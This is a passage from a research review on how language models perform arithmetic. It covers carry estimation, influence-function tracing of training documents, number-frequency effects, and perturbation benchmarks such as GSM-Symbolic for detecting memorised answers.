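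Other tests support the look-ahead rule more strongly. Both models were much less accurate on the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9, whether or not the units produced a carry. Just before the models wrote the first digit, a probe could read the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time. Llama-3-8B showed the same weakness with six-digit numbers, although it writes three digits at once. It handled a carry from the column just outside the group it was writing, but often missed one that started a column further away.

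Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Shape of Addition* that a network first estimates a carry as a decimal and then rounds it down, which could explain both the guesses and Gemma's better score. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The value passed to the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The network's estimate is slightly noisy, but not enough to change the carry here. In 167 + 281 + 151 = 599, however, the value is 1.99, and a small overestimate would make the carry 2 and the first digit 6.

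Wen and colleagues call this noisy quantisation. If δ is the part of the value after the decimal point and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the chance of an error is Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ). Here Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed value is more than z standard deviations above its average.

Qwen3-4B got about 86% of digits right but only 28% of whole sums when adding three ten-digit numbers. At the position examined most closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one. Errors clustered where the true value was close to a whole number, and the best fit for σ was about 0.05. σ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

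Each column counts for a tenth as much in the estimate as the column to its left, so noise hides the rightmost columns first. The table compares the two accounts for sums of two numbers, assuming the same noise as for sums of three.

| Sum | Total of the tens digits | Value passed to the hundreds | Chance of an error with one-column look-ahead | Chance of an error with noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
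| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1.40 | 0% | Almost 0% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 256 + 142 | 9 | 0.98 | 50% | 34% |
| 150 + 240 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |

The accounts mostly agree on which sums are hard, but a test with sums like 150 + 240 could tell them apart.

Wen and colleagues also changed Qwen's answers by pushing its activations towards a higher or lower carry. Smaller pushes were enough when the value was close to a whole number, as their account predicts. They then used probes to rebuild the answer from a column's total and its incoming carry. This got 96.0% of digits right with the probe's total and the true carry, but 90.5% with the true total and the probe's carry. The model evidently added the digits in each column well but was less accurate with the carry.

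Further training may reduce this noise. In a small transformer trained only on addition, Wen and colleagues found the same pattern of errors partway through training. By the end, the activations for different digits had separated into more distinct groups, as we would expect from a network that represents each digit more clearly.

### Multiplication errors that stay odd or even

Noisy carries don't explain errors in multiplication as well as they explain errors in addition. When Bolton and colleagues fitted the formula to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers, it did worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. One possible reason is that carries in multiplication are larger and more varied. In 99 × 99, the carry from the tens column is 17, while a carry in a sum of three numbers is at most 2.

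When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit usually still had the correct parity (odd or even). To Bolton and colleagues, this suggests that the model represents parity more reliably than exact digits. That would fit a representation that includes a circle with a period of 2. But a circle for the whole product isn't enough, because 12 and 22 are both even and their tens digits differ in parity. The model would need to represent the parity of the tens digit separately, and nobody has yet looked inside it to see whether it does.

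The pattern also varies between models. If wrong digits were chosen at random, about 44% would have the same parity as the correct digit, because four of the nine possible wrong digits do.

| Model | Wrong tens digits that were correctly odd or even | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
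| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right even though the pattern was weaker, so keeping track of odd and even doesn't by itself make a model accurate. In the two highest columns of the largest products, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one instead, so carrying errors may matter more there, as they do in addition.

### How far this machinery reaches

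In all these models, the mechanism works on numbers the model has never seen together, so the absence of a pair such as 47 + 48 from the training data matters little. But it doesn't work for numbers of every size. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, which is why Kantamneni and Tegmark kept to smaller numbers. Larger numbers also consist of several tokens, and a helix for each token doesn't give the model a way to combine them.

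Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in a model with 70 billion, but Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger models look further ahead. None of these accounts directly explains the success of the frontier models that multiplied 20-digit numbers perfectly in Mohsenvand's test, because those models could write out long working first. Written steps do make an approximate method more useful. Once a carry is written down, the model no longer has to estimate it from distant columns, and each pass through the network only has to handle a small sum such as 7 + 8 + 1.

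## Tracing answers back to training documents

Studies of a network's internals show how it reaches an answer, but not which training text led it to do so. The direct way to find out is to remove some of the text, retrain the model and compare the answers, as Hu and colleagues did when they cut squares out of the addition table. Retraining a large language model once for every training document is infeasible, so researchers estimate each document's effect without retraining.

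### Influence functions

The usual estimate comes from influence functions, a method borrowed from statistics. If one document had counted slightly more in training, the model's parameters would have settled at slightly different values, and the model would give a particular answer a slightly higher or lower probability. The influence of document x on that answer is

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the parameters, f for the logarithm of the answer's probability, and L(x, θ) for the model's loss on the document x, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The gradient, written ∇, lists the rates at which a quantity changes with each parameter. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves, and so how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters.

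Suppose a model has a single parameter and is trained on three documents containing the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The loss on each document is half the squared distance between its number and the parameter. Training sets the parameter to the average, 5, and H is 1. Giving the third document more weight raises the parameter at a rate of 9 − 5 = 4. If each unit increase in the parameter adds 0.1 to the log-probability of some answer, the third document has an influence of 0.4 on that answer, and the first has an influence of −0.3.

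### Two models and five million documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same text. Ranking all of that text for a single question would take about as much computing as the original training, so the researchers sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from across the training run. They ranked these by their influence on each model's answers to 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones.

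Both models found the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The models wrote out their working, and the researchers used only tasks on which a model got at least 80% of the answers right.

The researchers then measured how strongly the 5 million influence scores correlated for every pair of questions. Documents that made one slope answer more likely tended to do the same for slope questions with other numbers. For example, the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19) has a slope of −43, and the line through (90, 20) and (94, 64) has a slope of 11. The larger model's influence scores for these two problems had a correlation of 0.89. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, because each depended on different documents.

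Similar wording could also produce a correlation, so the researchers added control questions that look like the others but need no calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" In the smaller model, the scores for slope problems had an average correlation of 0.32 with one another and 0.05 with those for the controls. For each task, the table shows how many of the 190 question pairs correlated more strongly than any question from that task did with a question requiring no reasoning.

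| Model | Task | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 35B | Slopes | 138 of 190 |
| 7B | Slopes | 120 of 190 |
| 7B | Two-step arithmetic | 84 of 190 |
| 35B | Linear equations | 34 of 190 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on procedural knowledge in three of the four cases, and that superficial similarities mainly explain the correlations for linear equations. Layout also affects the correlations in the other cases. Two slope problems with the same answer, −22, had a correlation of only 0.55 in the smaller model, apparently because one solution had fewer line breaks. Two control questions, about children on a bus and marbles in a jar, had a correlation of 0.38 even though neither involves any calculation.

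### Procedures near the top, answers further down

For each question, the researchers also looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%). They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though they also counted answers whose steps were spread over several documents.

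The answers to single steps often did appear elsewhere in the sample. One document containing 4 + 5 = 9, a step in (5 + 4) × 2, ranked 2,140th for that problem. A page of exercises on the order of operations contains 5 − 3 = 2 and ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12. But the same page was among the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic problems, so it probably ranked highly because of the worked exercises rather than that one subtraction.

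Explanations of how to find a slope were among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Some were formulas and others were code, such as a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1. Some of the most useful documents state the procedure without any numbers, so "trained on the concept with different numbers" is too narrow a description.

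*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) supports the same conclusion without using influence functions. It compared the outputs of open models with the frequencies of short word sequences in their training text and found no significant match on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

Code was over-represented among the influential documents. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, supplied about ten times as many as chance would predict, and other code sources supplied about twice as many. But code was also over-represented among the documents that most lowered the probability of an answer, and in the rankings for control questions that only required repeating a number. So its prominence is weak evidence that models learn calculation from code. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning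 data and found that difficult mathematics examples and easy code examples were especially helpful across mathematics and code.

### How reliable are the rankings?

The opposite conclusion is still possible because the documents were a random sample. If the models relied on a few rare documents for each calculation, the sample would probably miss them and include only weakly relevant general documents to rank. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, because the sample contained many answers to individual steps and most of these had little influence.

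The researchers expected a model that reasons from general knowledge to rely on many documents, each with a small effect. Individual documents did usually influence reasoning answers less than factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But in the larger model, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. This was the opposite of what the researchers expected, though they say it could be noise.

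The two models also gave almost unrelated rankings, even though they were trained on the same text. When both answered the same question, their influence scores had an average correlation of 0.02. Larger models may rely on more abstractly related documents, as earlier work suggests, but the low correlation still makes it hard to identify particular documents as the source of an ability.

The scores are also approximations, since even a simplified Hessian for the smaller model contains about 70 billion numbers. The method ignores the later fine-tuning of both models and covers only the MLP layers, not the attention that moves digits between positions. To test the method, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions, some of which involve addition and subtraction. When they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and trained again, accuracy was 38%,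 compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 at random. The scores therefore identify examples that matter in fine-tuning, but the same test was not feasible for pretraining.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran such a test on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then trained the model again. If the new model didn't learn the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have taught it to the original model, and a good tracing method should rank them near the top for that model.

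For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training examples contained the same pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. Many of the other examples were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For facts, the figure was at most 35%. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

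Failing to find an answer in the top 500 documents is poor evidence that the model never learned from a document containing it. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is more informative, because the same method found the answers to many of the factual questions. That contrast could still be misleading if influence functions are worse at finding sums than facts, which Sindlinger and colleagues did not test.

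### Common numbers and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the public training text of GPT-J. They then asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. GPT-J was more than 20 percentage points more accurate with 24 than with 23, which is less common in the Pile. If the model applied one procedure to all numbers, it should have been about as accurate with both.

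With two solved examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of multiplication problems right overall. The accuracy gap between the most common tenth of the numbers and the rarest tenth was 77.6 points, so accuracy must have been at least 77.6% for the common numbers and at most 22.4% for the rare ones. On addition problems, the model scored 88.2% overall, and the gap was 16.8 points. There was no gap in converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, once the prompt contained eight examples.

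Even the rare numbers in this test occur millions of times in the Pile, so none of them was new to the model. The frequency of single numbers was enough to predict accuracy, so searching the training text for test problems, the usual check for benchmark contamination, would not have revealed the effect. Razeghi and colleagues make this point about OpenAI's search for GPT-3's test sums.

They don't claim that frequency causes the difference. Common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87 for reasons unrelated to training text. A cleaner test would compare numbers that are equally hard to multiply, or change how often numbers appear in the training text.

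Later studies partly repeat the finding. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) examines the digits that models write. In many kinds of data, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law, and the training text of the OLMo models has a similar skew. The researchers tested models on seven kinds of problem whose correct answers contain every digit equally often. Mistral-7B often used the digit 1 more than 12% of the time instead of 10%, and used 8 and 9 too rarely. The skew was stronger in the first wrong digit of incorrect answers, possibly because the model defaults to common digits when it is uncertain. Disabling a small set of neurons that favour particular digits corrected some of the errors, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

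*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had predicted this kind of bias. It argued that because language models learn by predicting text, the probability of an answer should affect their accuracy even when only one answer is correct, and should matter more than the probability of the question. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) still found traces of this effect in OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The model used more tokens when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but a difference appeared when the researchers chose harder cases, so high scores can hide an effect of frequency.

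*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no clear advantage for common numbers. However, it studied models that don't write answers but turn text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, for search and comparison. It also inferred how common a number was from the size of its embedding instead of counting occurrences. For both reasons, it is only weak evidence against an effect of frequency on arithmetic.

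### One procedure, uneven reliability

A model can use the same procedure for all numbers and still carry it out less reliably with some of them. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time with common numbers and 90% of the time with rare ones. If errors are independent, a three-step calculation succeeds about 97% of the time with common numbers and 73% with rare ones.

The two lines of research also measured different things. The influence scores cover a whole written solution, which mostly explains the steps of subtracting the coordinates and then dividing. Documents about slopes could teach these steps while the model learned 19 − 62 = −43 elsewhere. Ruis and colleagues observe that the numbers hardly seemed to affect the correlations. GPT-J had to give its products without any working, so its score depended entirely on the calculation.

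How often a number appears in training could affect arithmetic through the model's internal representation of that number. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that in most of the open models tested, number embeddings follow a pattern of waves, much like the circles in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. Embeddings that fit this pattern less precisely accounted for some of the arithmetic errors, and moving them closer to it raised accuracy. If rare numbers have less precise embeddings, a model would make more mistakes with them even if it added all numbers by the same method.

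This explanation fits GPT-J's addition results better than its multiplication results. GPT-J fails on more than three-quarters of the products with its rarest numbers, so it may not have a shared procedure for multiplication. It could instead have memorised much of the multiplication table for common numbers.

### Practice on abstract procedures

Researchers can test whether practice on one procedure helps with another by adding the practice themselves. Influence scores and number counts can't settle this question. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first trained small transformers on abstract sequences without any arithmetic. One task was to remove repeated symbols. Another was to predict a cellular automaton, a row of 0s and 1s that changes by a fixed rule, as in Gray's experiment. They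 then trained the networks on arithmetic and sorting.

*Procedural Pretraining*, the longer 2026 study from the same group, compares these networks with others that had no such practice. The figures show the average proportion of correct digits or, for sorting, correct tokens.

| Earlier practice | Adding 5-digit numbers | Adding 10-digit numbers, digits reversed | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
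| Removing repeated symbols | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Cellular automaton | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |

Training on one procedure can help with another, but it can also do harm. Training models to remove repeated symbols improved sorting but made reversed addition much worse. Some of the harm came from the non-attention layers. When the researchers reset those layers and kept only the attention layers from this training, accuracy on five-digit addition rose to 81.1%.

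The benefits depended on the order of the symbols. Networks that practised on the same sequences in shuffled order did no better than networks without practice. Shinnick and colleagues found that the best abstract practice helped more with multiplication than pretraining on ordinary web text did. They can't yet explain why a particular procedure helps with one task and not another.

All the networks also trained on the final task, so none learned to add from the automaton alone. The test problems came from the same range as the training problems, so the experiments don't show whether such practice helps with longer numbers or held-out regions. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points around the 91.0% for reversed addition.

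*Procedural Pretraining* extends the approach to language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In one experiment with a smaller model, about 10 million tokens of abstract practice replaced 14% of a mathematics training set without making the model worse at predicting mathematical text. The experiment measured prediction over the whole text, so it doesn't show whether the model solved more problems correctly.

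## Asking finished models the same question with other numbers

Tracing an answer to its sources requires the training text, which the companies behind most leading models don't publish. Researchers can test a finished model without that text. They change the numbers in a word problem, keep its wording and reasoning the same, and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. If the model has learned the concept, its accuracy should change little.

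### One problem, two sets of numbers

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a problem from GSM8K. Natalia sells clips to some of her friends in April and a fraction of that number in May, and the task is to find the total number of clips she sold.

| Version | April | May | Calculation | Answer |
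|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | Half as many | 48 + 48/2 | 72 |
| Altered | 30 | A fifth as many | 30 + 30/5 | 36 |

The same procedure solves both versions, and the second is no harder. But GSM8K and its solutions have been public since 2021, so a model's training data may include the answer that Natalia sold 72 clips. Researchers call it contamination when test questions leak into the training data. A contaminated model could answer the original from memory and fail on the altered version, so many researchers take a drop in accuracy as a sign of memorising.

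A drop can also come from harder arithmetic or from chance. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions will score between 72% and 88% in about 95% of tests. The three causes should produce different patterns of results.

| Cause of the drop | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A remembered answer | The model gives the old answer to the new question |
| Harder arithmetic | The drop shrinks when the new numbers are no larger, or when a computer does the calculation |
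| Chance | The drop disappears with other questions, and some models improve |

### GSM-Symbolic

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one in 50 ways, changing names as well as numbers. It tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 variants. Each prompt included eight solved examples and an instruction to work step by step.

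Most models did worse on the variants, but some dropped much more than others. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, fell from 53.0% on the originals to 41.4% on the variants. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, and OpenAI's o1-mini improved from 93.0% to 94.5%.

Average accuracy stayed close to the original score when only the names changed, and fell further when the numbers changed. A new name leaves both the answer and the arithmetic the same, while new numbers change both. Either remembered answers or the change in arithmetic could therefore have caused the larger drop, and this comparison can't separate them.

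Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. They argue that arithmetic is not the problem, since the numbers stayed within a range that the models could handle. In the solutions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But if a solution contains four calculations and errors are independent, even this small gap lowers accuracy by about two points, a quarter of the eight points that this model lost.

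A longer dispute concerned how much chance affected the scores. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of variants were more than 12 points apart, which the researchers present as a sign of fragile reasoning. But if the model had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about four points, and the measured value was only three. Ivanova and colleagues also objected in a published critique that the score on the 100 original questions is uncertain, and that several of the reported drops are not statistically significant after accounting for this.

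Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that understanding shouldn't be treated as a matter of chance, because a pupil who can do half the questions on a test will get the same half right every time, whatever the names in them. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their reply describes an ideal solver well. Gemma 2 9B clearly isn't one, because it failed on some renamed versions of questions it had answered correctly, but a model can be unreliable without having memorised any answers.

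Adding information to the problems lowered accuracy much more than changing their numbers did. Phi-3.5-mini, another small Microsoft model, dropped from 88.0% to 82.1% on the ordinary variants, but to 44.8% on variants with two extra conditions. GPT-4o dropped to 63.1% when the problems included an irrelevant remark. One such problem mentioned that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average, and o1-mini subtracted them from the total. These models handled new numbers fairly well but had trouble selecting which numbers to use.

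### The same test with other statistics

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. Its analysis accounts for differences in difficulty between questions and for the link between each original and its 50 variants. Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Running 20 tests makes false alarms likely, so the paper also applied a stricter standard that corrects for this, and only Phi-2 met it.

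The table compares the two studies. Each cell gives accuracy on the originals, then on the variants.

| Model | Mirzadeh and colleagues | Długosz and colleagues | Significant on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% → 41.4% | 60.0% → 39.7% | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% → 82.1% | 87.0% → 79.4% | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% → 88.3% | 90.0% → 87.6% | No |
| Gemma 7B | 50.0% → 25.6% | 48.0% → 47.7% | No |

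Gemma 7B had the largest drop in the first study, 24 points, but almost no drop in the second. The first study reports the same score on the variants for this model and its instruction-tuned version, so that score may be a copying error.

Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants. If there were no real difference, we would expect about half to improve. The models' results aren't independent, because they all answered the same questions, but the variants were probably a little harder for most of them, or the originals a little more familiar.

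The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Długosz and colleagues measured how much a question's numbers might add to its difficulty by summing the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. For example, a question containing 48 and 100 scores 1.7 + 2 = 3.7. After they controlled for this sum, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

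Larger numbers don't necessarily fully explain those four cases. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Before the adjustment, Phi-3.5-mini's odds on a variant were 0.33 times its odds on an original. After it, they were 0.59 times, so larger numbers seem to account for a good part of the drop. For Gemma 2B, the ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, though the estimated drop became harder to distinguish from chance.

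The researchers also tried four other prompts. Two reworded the solved examples, and two asked for a short Python program so that a computer did the calculation. In five of the eight models, the change in accuracy was not significant with any of these prompts. For two of the five, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers see no explanation for the original drop other than patterns learned in training. The result for Llama 3 8B, also one of the five, is weaker evidence, because a simple rewording cut its accuracy on the original questions from 55% to 21% and it often gave no answer.

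Phi-2 had the clearest drop, but when asked for a program, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants. It could evidently work out what to calculate but often got the result wrong when it had to do the arithmetic itself. Its drop remained significant after the adjustment for larger numbers, so their size doesn't fully explain it. Phi-2 may also have memorised calculations from the originals, such as 48/2 = 24, and had to do new ones for the variants. If so, memory and weak arithmetic both contributed to the drop.

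With only 100 original questions, the test can easily miss a moderate effect. A drop of 7.1 points in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, for example, was not significant. The study also includes no commercial or recent models, and the largest has 27 billion parameters.

### When new numbers change the work

*GSM-Symbolic* kept the steps of each problem the same, but changing a number can also change how many steps a problem needs. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) similarly notes that new numbers test memorisation well but also alter the mathematical constraints.

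*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares models with people on 50 problems about exponential growth. One problem is to work out when a virus spreading through a city will have infected a certain share of the population. The accuracy figures are averages over all 50 problems for five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

| Numbers changed | Infections | Whole city infected after | Share in the question | Answer | Accuracy |
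|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Double every day | 6 days | Half | 5 days | 86.8% |
| Two | Triple every day | 6 days | 1/27 | 3 days | 68.5% |
| Three | Triple every three days | 36 days | 1/27 | 27 days | 53.1% |

People's accuracy did not fall significantly. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models match problems to similar ones in their training data. They correctly say that the new numbers leave the mathematical principle unchanged, but the new numbers also make the procedure longer. The original needs one step back in time, from the whole city to half of it. The altered versions need three, because 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, and in the last version each step takes three days. A model that had only learned to subtract one day would fail, much as Charton and Narayanan's networks failed when a number needed more passes through a loop than they had learned. More than 93% of the models' errors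 on the altered problems involved wrong steps, not just wrong arithmetic.

The human comparison is small. Five researchers from the same laboratory each answered a fifth of the problems.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, showed no significant drop when the numbers changed. But it averaged only 10.0% on three sets of problems that kept most of the wording and changed the mathematics, for example by making the virus infect the same number of people every day. In 82.5% of its wrong answers, it treated the problem as the original and gave the original's answer. So o1-preview could use new numbers in a familiar problem, but often failed when similar wording described a different problem.

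### Looking for the old answer

A fall in accuracy is indirect evidence that a model remembered the answer. A more direct test is whether it still gives the old answer after a change that should make that answer wrong. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, using three open models that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1. They took GSM8K problems in 11 languages, kept only those that a model could solve without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, and then changed one number in each.

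| Model size | Old answer without reasoning (English) | Old answer with reasoning (English) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31% | 25% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% |

These figures are upper limits on how much the models remembered. In about 10% of the altered problems, the old answer was still correct, which could account for around half of the largest model's 20%. The figures also come from ten attempts per problem, so the old answer had more chances to appear. If the change was small, a model that estimates an answer instead of working it out could give the old one by chance. The test also selected problems a model could solve without any working, whose answers it is most likely to have memorised.

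The effect of reasoning is still informative despite these flaws. All three models gave the old answer less often when they could write out their steps, so writing them out evidently led the models to use the new number. Liu and colleagues also reworded the problems without changing the numbers. The largest model solved 81% of the reworded English problems without reasoning and 99% with it. It didn't need the exact original text, although the numbers alone might have been enough for it to recall the answer.

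Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, removed the question from maths problems. In one GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The deleted last sentence asks for his profit. Each of the 13 models still gave the expected answer to between 20% and 37% of these incomplete problems. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did so for 35.2% of them, compared with 97.4% of complete problems.

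Sun and colleagues suspect that the models remembered the problems, but the models could also have guessed the missing questions, because school problems usually lead to one obvious quantity. Anyone who reads about Josh's purchase and repairs, for example, can guess that the question will be about profit. Deleting the question from versions with new numbers would help to tell the two explanations apart. A model that guesses the question would give the correct answer for the new numbers, while one that relies on memory would give the old answer or none.

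### Does the drop persist in newer models?

Tests of models from 2025 and 2026 have given conflicting results. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on 1,000 *GSM-Symbolic* variants, which change the names and numbers in a problem, and on their originals. Accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the variants. The model solved only the original in 18 pairs, only the variant in 5, and both or neither in the other 977.

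If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a split as uneven as 18 to 5 only about 1% of the time. But the pairs come from at most 100 templates, and a few awkward problems can account for most of the difference. In one, Allan has 40 cannoli, buys 60 more, and also buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". This could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he has just bought or than the 100 he now has. A model whose training data included the published solution could use the reading the author intended.

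Some of the remaining errors aren't clearly the model's fault. In another problem, Pat is filling a flower bed 111 feet long with plants that are 1 foot wide, leaving gaps of 1.5 feet between them. Pat already has 17 plants, and the task is to calculate the cost of the rest at $6 each. Haiku consistently answered about $162. If each plant and its gap take up 2.5 feet, 44 plants fit, so Pat needs 27 more, which cost $162. The official answer, $342, follows only if we ignore the width of the plants. Kutakh thinks the model misunderstood the problem, but allows that the question may be ambiguous.

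Harder arithmetic doesn't seem to explain Haiku's small drop, because accuracy still fell by 1.7 points when the model wrote a program and a computer did the calculation. Memory is difficult to rule out, though. *GSM-Symbolic* was public before Haiku's training data cutoff, so the model may have seen the variants too, which would make the drop look smaller than it should.

Barker and colleagues avoided this problem by creating new variants, and found much larger drops. They tested DeepSeek-R1 70B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. New numbers lowered accuracy on GSM8K problems by 12.2 to 25.8 points. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of shorter, more regular problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%.

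Part of the drop comes from altering only problems that GPT-OSS had already solved, which set its accuracy on the originals at 100%. If it normally solved 95% of such problems, it would lose about five points on a second test even with the numbers unchanged. That is too little to explain a drop of 12 points or more.

Faulty variants could explain more of the drop. GPT-OSS itself turned each problem into a formula, proposed new numbers and marked the words that had to change, while ordinary code inserted the changes and calculated the new answer. This can go wrong when a problem mentions the same quantity twice. For example, a problem might give tables "a capacity of two people each" and later say that each had two people. If only the first mention changes, the text no longer fits the calculated answer. The researchers added checks for such mistakes but acknowledge that these don't prove that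 every variant is equivalent to its original. If one variant in eight had a wrong official answer, even a perfect model would appear to lose about 12 points. Longer problems offer more chances for mistakes, so the small drops on the simpler sets are consistent with either faulty variants or weaker reasoning.

*GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) altered school problems in Bangla in several ways. The best open models solved more than 85% of the problems with new numbers, but most models stayed below 80% when a problem needed an extra operation. As in *GSM-Symbolic*, adding reasoning steps seems to have lowered accuracy more than changing the numbers did.

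Writing new problems from scratch avoids contamination without relying on an old template. GSM1K is a set of such problems in the style of GSM8K, and its creators kept it private to prevent leaks. A model that does well on GSM8K but clearly worse on GSM1K has probably benefited from familiar questions.

Mathematics competitions also supply new problems every year. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a difficult American school competition, Sun and colleagues measured 88.7% for o3 and 86.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study doesn't establish that the models' training ended before the problems appeared, so the models could have remembered answers. Liu and colleagues tested smaller reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems and found that they rarely reached the right answer until they had written out much of their working. A model that had memorised the answers should have been able to give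 them straight away.

None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of 2026 on altered word problems. The perfect scores in Mohsenvand's comparison don't show how well models would do on such problems, because setting up a word problem is a separate skill from multiplying.

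## Long sums and long procedures in current models

As of late 2026, the strongest commercial models rarely get a long sum or product wrong if they can write out their working. Mohsenvand's comparison from October 2026 includes 100 sums of two numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits, as well as the 120 products that three of the models all got right. There were 20 problems per length, and the models had one attempt at each, without a calculator. The table shows how many they got exactly right.

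| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 15-digit products | 20-digit products | All 220 problems | Failures that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 217 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 216 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 207 | 9 of 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 199 | 17 of 21 |
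| Mistral Large 4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 7 | 168 | 48 of 52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 156 | 18 of 64 |
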